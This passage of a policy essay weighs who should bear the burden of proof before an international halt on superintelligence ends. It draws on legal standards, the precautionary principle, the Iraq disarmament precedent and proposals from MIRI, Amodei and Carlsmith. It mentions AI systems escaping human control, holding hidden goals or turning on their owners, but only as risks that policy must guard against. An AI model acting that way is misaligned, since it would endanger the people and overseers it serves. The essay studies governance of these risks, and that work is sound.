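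One of the plan's authors replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. He mainly worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with few other computers. The project might come within a few years of superintelligence while negotiations over restarting AI dragged on. The commenter answered that spies would probably discover such a project, that other powers would then bomb it, and that the chips would mostly wear out after about five years anyway. Relying on bombing secret data centres is clearly dangerous too.

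The two sides also disagree about what people would do with several decades. Some supporters of a long halt, including MIRI, want to use the time to increase human intelligence. The plan's author doubted that this would clearly help, since many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already highly intelligent. He also thought it would take at least 40 years to raise intelligence substantially across the population, even if progress were extremely fast. A halt with a 50% chance of failing every ten years would have about a 6% chance of lasting 40 years.

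### What each side has to assume

Much of the dispute comes down to whether safety research advances faster than the halt decays. Suppose that researchers remove 10% of the remaining AI risk in each year that the halt holds, and that the halt has a yearly chance h of collapsing into a race. If the race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and the remaining risk of lifting the halt carefully is p, waiting one more year and then lifting it carries a risk of

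0.8h + 0.9p(1 − h).

Waiting is safer only while this is lower than p, so p must be above 0.8h/(0.1 + 0.9h). The next table gives the risk at which the authority should stop waiting, both for this case and for one in which a collapse is only half as dangerous, perhaps because governments have dismantled the chip supply chain.

| Yearly chance that the halt collapses | Lift at this risk if a collapse carries an 80% chance of catastrophe | Lift at this risk if a collapse carries a 40% chance |
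|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (50% in ten years) | 33% | 17% |
| 1% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The calculation ignores lost cures, lost income and the danger of lock-in. Even an authority that cared only about avoiding an AI catastrophe should lift a fragile halt once the risk of one falls to 33%, because another year of waiting would then add more danger than it removed. Faster research makes a longer wait worthwhile. If researchers removed half of the remaining risk each year, the threshold for lifting the halt would fall from 33% to 10%. The 6.7% row probably overstates the risk of collapse, since the 50% estimate includes agreements that degrade without collapsing.

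Someone who wants to use a slowdown of about ten years and then end it has to assume that the agreement behind it will stay fragile even if governments try hard to strengthen it. They must also assume that people can control expert-level AI and that its research will make stronger systems safer. If that research doesn't, the ten years may end with more capable AI and much the same risk.

Someone who wants a halt of many decades has to assume that governments can keep the yearly chance of the halt collapsing very low, or make a collapse much less dangerous. They also have to assume that inspectors can keep finding secret projects as hardware gets cheaper, and that either alignment research will progress without help from stronger AI or the world will become wiser in the meantime. If nobody uses a long halt for research, the eventual launch could be as dangerous as it would have been at the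 start.

Nobody knows the yearly chance of collapse, because no international halt on advanced AI has ever existed. Arms control treaties are an imperfect guide. Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, whereas AI might. A government that believed this would therefore have a stronger reason to keep an AI agreement than it had to keep New START, but one that didn't would mainly see the advantage of being first.

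## Who should have to prove that the danger has passed

Nobody can measure in advance how fast alignment research will progress or how likely an international halt is to collapse, so an authority may reach its next review with inconclusive evidence. It needs a rule, called the burden of proof, that determines which side loses in that case. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win.

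An authority needs a burden of proof because its members may never agree on the probability of danger. If they did agree, the threshold formula would be enough, since it gives an answer for any probability.

### What courts do

The standard of proof can vary widely even when the burden falls on the same side. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden, so a defendant who says nothing goes free unless prosecutors prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases the claimant also bears the burden, but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false.

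In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone gave the usual reason for the criminal standard when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then under the threshold formula a court should convict only when it is at least 91% sure of guilt.

When an authority considers declaring the acute risk period over, it is unclear who should be presumed innocent, as a defendant is in a criminal trial. People who fear superintelligence give that presumption to humanity, so they want developers to prove that their systems are safe. Those who fear emergency powers give it to the citizens living under them, and want the government to prove that it still needs those powers. Both views make sense, but they concern different measures, and an authority can end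 one measure while keeping another. For example, it can keep a ban on superintelligence and still stop its inspectors from reading private messages.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental policy has a rule for deciding under uncertainty, the precautionary principle. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This lets governments act on incomplete evidence but doesn't assign the burden of proof. Scientists and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and put that burden on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

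The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle seems to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence. But tracking every advanced chip and questioning researchers about their ideas are also activities that could do irreversible damage.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general version of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If precaution means avoiding anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until its safety is certain protects people from side effects but leaves patients untreated. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. With AI, extinction is much easier to picture than the deaths of patients whose cure arrives five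 years late.

Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Governments should compare the worst outcome of each option and give special weight to avoiding the worst of these, provided that the precautions are cost-effective and don't create catastrophic risks of their own. The principle favours continuing a halt on superintelligence in many cases, since the worst result of lifting it is extinction and the enforcers have no superintelligence to abuse. It is much less helpful when one government has exclusive control of a very powerful AI, because both releasing the AI and leaving it in that government's hands could end in an existential catastrophe.

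The philosopher Daniel Steel tried to defend the general principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring precautions to be proportionate. On his account, a usable rule has to specify a harm, a precaution, and how much evidence of the harm justifies taking the precaution. The rule must also be consistent, so it can't forbid the precaution it recommends. If several precautions pass this test, governments should choose the least costly.

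A rule against anything that could cause an existential catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism would forbid building a misaligned superintelligence. Licensing large AI projects would probably pass the consistency test, because it is hard to see how a licensing office could ruin humanity's prospects. Giving one government exclusive control of the strongest AI would fail, because an AI-enabled coup could plausibly cause such a catastrophe too. Supporters of exclusive control would have to find another precaution or demand stronger evidence of harm, and that standard would then apply to the danger from AI as well. If tracking chips protected people almost as well as reading researchers' private messages, Steel's preference for the least burdensome precaution would rule out reading the messages.

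Steel's tests won't end the dispute, because people can still argue about which mechanisms are plausible. But the tests show why a single burden of proof for all emergency measures would be a mistake, since the same fear of catastrophe that justifies one measure can count against another.

### How current proposals would end

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ widely on what would have to happen before restrictions ended. Tens of thousands of people signed the oldest one compared here, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025.

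| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public, with no named body to speak for them | Broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | The ban continues |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China, by consensus | No binding test, only suggested conditions | The halt continues |
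| Plan A, as described in *Introducing Plan A* | The United States and China together | Near-certainty that AI systems are fully aligned | AI stays at about the level of the best human experts |
| Amodei's pacing essays | Companies, with outside evaluators and a government that can block models | Risk assessments and tests of each new model | Development continues unless the government finds an unacceptable risk |
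| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress and a new federal regulator | For the pause, a working regulator with clear rules | The pause can end anyway, but the ban on superintelligence remains |

The statement puts the whole burden of proof on people who want to build superintelligence, but nobody has the job of judging whether they have met it. Its two conditions, scientific agreement and public support, also measure different things. Scientists could agree that the danger had passed while voters still opposed superintelligence because they feared for their jobs. The public has every right to refuse a technology for that reason, but the ban would then no longer be an emergency measure against an existential catastrophe.

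MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out far more institutions and procedures, but nothing in it would oblige the parties to end the halt. The treaty has no end date. A council that starts with only the United States and China as members can amend it, but both must agree, so either country could keep the halt going by itself. All parties would meet every three years to review how the treaty was working, but nobody would have to show that the halt was still necessary. A country could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack any later attempt to build superintelligence.

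The report that accompanies the treaty suggests conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI carefully would also have to be in place. World leaders might add that they must first deal with unemployment, geopolitical instability and the concentration of power. These are serious problems, but each extra condition makes it more likely that the halt will outlast the acute danger.

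Plan A requires different levels of certainty for different steps. People would give AI systems final control of things like nuclear weapons only once they were very certain that the systems were fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. Building a superintelligence would require even more certainty. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that if the AIs then needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them the time. By that point, aligned AI would be preventing wars and broken agreements, so waiting would be much less dangerous. The standard therefore rises as the harm from a needless wait (L) falls, which matches the threshold formula.

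Amodei starts from the opposite default. He writes that he believes people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so development continues when there is doubt. He would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, following a set procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, which an agency could extend. If the agency had learned nothing decisive by the end of that period and didn't extend it, the company could go ahead. Developers would bear part of the burden too, because Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe. But he doesn't propose a halt, so a declaration that the danger had passed wouldn't be needed to end one.

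The American bill's new regulator could be operating while AI was still as dangerous as ever, so the end of the pause would be little evidence that the acute risk period was over. The bill would mainly determine who makes the next decision.

### Can developers meet the burden?

Putting the burden on developers helps only if someone competent judges their evidence. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) examines a rule under which a company must convince independent auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company must stop development until it addresses their concerns.

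This rule is strict on paper, but Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of causing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies and politicians pressed them to approve. He expects companies to carry on much as before, but with official approval. A regulator that accepts weak arguments could even leave people worse off, if its approval makes them less careful.

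Lifland also thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because people know so little about measuring these risks. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the dangers of their own work. The "high confidence" he wants before anyone builds existentially dangerous AI could mean 90% to one official and 99.9% to another. If an authority doesn't set a number before the review, it will probably argue about the number and the evidence at the same time.

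### Should the standard be proof?

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, wants to put a heavy burden of proof on developers. He thinks it should be illegal to take a dangerous step in AI development until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He wants developers' arguments to be at least as detailed as those that regulators demand for nuclear power or commercial flight. But he opposes very high absolute standards, such as formal proof or near-total consensus.

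His reason is that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers persist during a halt, so each further year of delay has to reduce the AI risk enough to justify continued exposure to them. Once the remaining AI risk is about 1%, another year of research may not reduce it enough, but a rule requiring proof that the danger has passed would keep the halt in place anyway. Carlsmith accepts that ending restrictions could be right while a significant risk of misalignment remains, if the available ways of continuing them have become worse.

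The first reason for a very high standard is the size of the possible loss. If an authority should declare the danger over only when its probability is below 1%, it needs near-consensus among experts. MIRI's draft treaty cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Even if everyone else had said zero, the average would have been at least 3.8%. For the average to fall below 1%, fewer than one in ten could give a chance that high.

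A strict standard may also be easier to defend against pressure. Companies can always argue that a risk of 1.2% is close enough to 1%, but it is harder to argue that an unfinished proof is close enough to a finished one. MIRI's draft treaty makes changes difficult partly so that governments can't weaken the limits whenever convenient.

A single outlier can greatly change the average of experts' answers, however. On a panel of 50, one member who put the chance of catastrophe at 60% would raise the average to 1.2%, even if the other 49 saw no risk. Whoever chose the panel could then decide the outcome. People who fear AI may also be more likely to study its dangers and less likely to work for companies that build it. An authority would have to examine the reasons for an outlying estimate instead of just averaging it with the others.

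Even a formal proof that an AI system is aligned would leave some risk. Computer scientists had proved important security properties of the procedure that Wi-Fi devices use to agree on an encryption key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that attackers could trick devices into reinstalling a key already in use and then decrypt some of their traffic. The proofs were correct, but they hadn't covered when a device should install the key. A proof of alignment would likewise depend on whether it described the system, the world and human interests correctly. It would be excellent evidence, but an authority that required it could wait decades and still face some risk.

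### Iraq and the demand to prove a negative

Iraq shows what can happen when a government has to prove that a danger no longer exists. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its work on nuclear weapons. Sanctions on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. There were good reasons to put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and until 1995 denied having made biological weapons.

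In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons without inspectors present or complete records, so it couldn't prove its later claim that the weapons were gone. In February 2003 the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that one document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against jumping to the conclusion that the chemicals existed, but said he couldn't rule it out. The American and British governments had already concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, and they invaded the following month.

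The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country, found no stockpiles, and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. By then Iraqis had lived under sanctions for more than 12 years. The sanctions deepened their poverty, although researchers dispute how many people died as a result. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians.

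The standard of proof was only one cause. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, and Saddam Hussein, its ruler, seems to have wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons. The American government also wanted Saddam gone. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, which gave Iraq less reason to cooperate with the inspectors. An AI developer or a rival country would likewise have little reason to open its data centres to inspectors if it expected the halt to continue whatever they found.

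South Africa's disarmament went much better. The country dismantled its six nuclear bombs before disclosing them in 1993, so inspectors hadn't watched this happen either. But the government invited them in, gave them wide access and let them examine records of how much enriched uranium it had produced. The inspectors compared the records with the remaining material and found no sign that any weapons were left. They could report exactly what they had checked, although this didn't prove that South Africa had hidden nothing.

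An AI authority would have the same difficulty if it demanded proof that no country had a secret project or that no system had a hidden goal. It could instead ask for evidence that inspectors can collect, such as complete chip records or a system's performance on tests its developers hadn't seen. People would have to keep the chip records from the first day of the halt, because nobody could reconstruct them years later.

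MIRI's draft treaty cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed a breakdown in inspections, as a precedent for using force against a country that tries to build superintelligence. Its rules for ending such an attack include evidence that the country has surrendered or destroyed its chips and evidence that it has stopped all dangerous work. Inspectors could confirm the first, but the second would be much harder to certify, and a country that had really stopped might be unable to show it.

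Iraq shows that a lack of proof can be very weak evidence of danger, especially when no honest party could have supplied that proof. It doesn't show that strict standards of proof are always wrong. Other countries could have recovered from wrongly believing that Iraq had disarmed, but nobody could recover from a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone.

### A divided panel

Imagine a country that has taken part in an international halt for 12 years. Its legislature has decided to support lifting the ban on superintelligence only if the probability of danger is below 1%. Half of an independent expert panel puts the probability at 0.2% and half at 5%, and neither half can find a mistake in the other's reasoning. If the legislature gives both halves equal weight, the probability is 2.6%.

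The government also uses two other emergency powers. Its inspectors search AI researchers' private messages for forbidden work, and its security services have exclusive use of the strongest existing AI. Experts are just as divided over whether either power still protects anyone. The outcome depends on how the law allocates the burden of proof:

| Burden of proof | Ban on superintelligence | Searches of private messages | Exclusive use of the strongest AI |
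|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly on those who would declare the danger over | Continues | Continue | Continues |
| Split by measure | Continues | End | Ends |
| Shifting with time, through rising majorities for every measure | Ends | End | Ends |

### The burden on those who would declare

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, gives a reason to put the whole burden of proof on those who would end the emergency. She thinks regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little. She also thinks a halt is very unlikely to last extremely long, since people won't forget about a technology that could do so much good. She compares worrying that it will to refusing to let anyone put out the fire when you are burning, in case you can never get warm again.

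This allocation gives the right answer about the ban in the example, because 2.6% is above the legislature's 1% limit. It does much worse on the other powers, because even after 12 years of searches, nobody has to show that the searches have stopped a single dangerous project. Grace's argument doesn't help here, because a country could restart AI development while still reading people's messages.

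If uncertainty keeps the government's powers in place, officials who want to keep them also have a reason to prolong the uncertainty. They can classify research, refuse permission for experiments or appoint a panel whose members are sure to disagree. The law could partly prevent this by requiring the government to fund independent research and publish its own evidence, even though those who want the powers to end still have to persuade the legislature.

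Developers can also exploit repeated reviews. Suppose a dangerous proposal has a 1% chance of being approved by mistake at each annual review. If the mistakes are independent, it has almost a 10% chance of being approved at least once in ten reviews. Requiring substantial new evidence for each application would reduce that risk, though it might also delay a safe proposal whose first application was weak.

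### Splitting the burden by measure

The law could instead keep bans on dangerous systems in force by default but let the most intrusive powers expire unless the government regularly justified them again. In the example, the ban on building a superintelligence would remain, but the searches would stop. The security services would also lose their exclusive use of the strongest AI. The system would stay under guard so that nobody could copy it, while courts, opposition parties and independent researchers would gain supervised access.

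This fits Steel's consistency requirement, because the powers that could themselves lead to a catastrophe no longer get the benefit of the doubt. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever has the relevant information, since developers know most about their own systems and the government knows most about what its searches have found.

MIRI's draft treaty already contains parts of such a split. It presumes that anyone who trains an AI above the legal limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. An attack to stop such a project, by contrast, requires credible evidence and a public statement of the conditions for ending it. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can tighten some limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The treaty sets no similar time limit on interviewing researchers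 or monitoring where they work.

The split is riskiest when a ban depends on an intrusive power. Suppose there is a 50% chance that searching messages is useful, and that useful searches reduce the yearly risk of catastrophe from secret projects by 0.1 percentage points. The expected reduction is then 0.05 percentage points. If permanent authoritarian rule would be about as bad as such a catastrophe, ending the searches is right if they create a 0.1% yearly chance of it, but a mistake if they create only a 0.01% chance.

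The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, so the government could be required to justify the searches, but only by showing that they are more likely than not to do more good than harm. The searches would still end if the evidence were exactly balanced, but the government could resume them quickly if it found better evidence. Chip records intrude much less on private life and are very hard to rebuild after a gap, so they should continue by default, along with the ban.

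Officials would have an incentive to describe every power as essential to the ban. Legislators should therefore list in advance which powers expire, and let an independent court settle disputes. Legislators will probably misclassify some powers, but correcting those mistakes is easier than removing a power that never expires.

### Shifting the burden with time

Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes that in terrorist emergencies, emergency powers should become harder to extend the longer they last. The executive could act alone only briefly, until the legislature could meet. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two months. The next extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a simple majority can approve the first extension of a state of emergency but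 later ones need 60%.

Rising majorities address the weakness of yearly renewals that a president or a ruling party can approve without help. They would work well for the searches in the example, because if the legislature divided as evenly as the panel, the government would fall far short of 80% and the searches would end. The searches could still continue if there were a real consensus for them.

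The same rule would be reckless if applied to the ban. Just over a fifth of legislators could end the ban, even though the panel's average estimate of the danger was more than twice the permitted level. Ackerman designed his rule for attacks that shock a country and may not recur. But superintelligence doesn't become safer just because time passes, and better AI methods may make ending a halt more dangerous.

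The rule also doesn't fit a treaty controlled by only the United States and China, because a 60% majority of two votes requires both. Either country could end the halt if continuing it required both to agree, or prolong it if ending it required both. A larger council could use rising majorities, but the two countries with the most advanced AI might not accept being outvoted.

The burden could instead shift once developers met conditions the authority had set in advance, such as five years of successful alignment work reproduced by independent researchers. Opponents of lifting the ban would then have to identify a specific remaining danger. In the example, the pessimistic half of the panel couldn't find a mistake in the optimists' reasoning, so the ban might end at an estimated risk of 2.6%. The legislature could limit this by shifting the burden only for small, reversible steps, such as permitting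 a slightly more capable system in a guarded data centre.

Setting the burden of proof separately for each measure handles the example best, especially if the intrusive powers also need rising majorities. But if the panel remained divided, the ban on superintelligence could still continue indefinitely, 12 years at a time.

The legislature can reduce that risk by reviewing the 1% limit as well as the evidence. Carlsmith notes that safety standards may have to change if unapproved projects are catching up, and MIRI acknowledges in its draft treaty that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of building superintelligence themselves. If inspectors learned that a reckless secret project was two years from superintelligence and that nobody could stop it, waiting would protect people much less, and the legislature might reasonably raise its limit to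 5%. The same divided panel's average of 2.6% would then be low enough to lift the ban.
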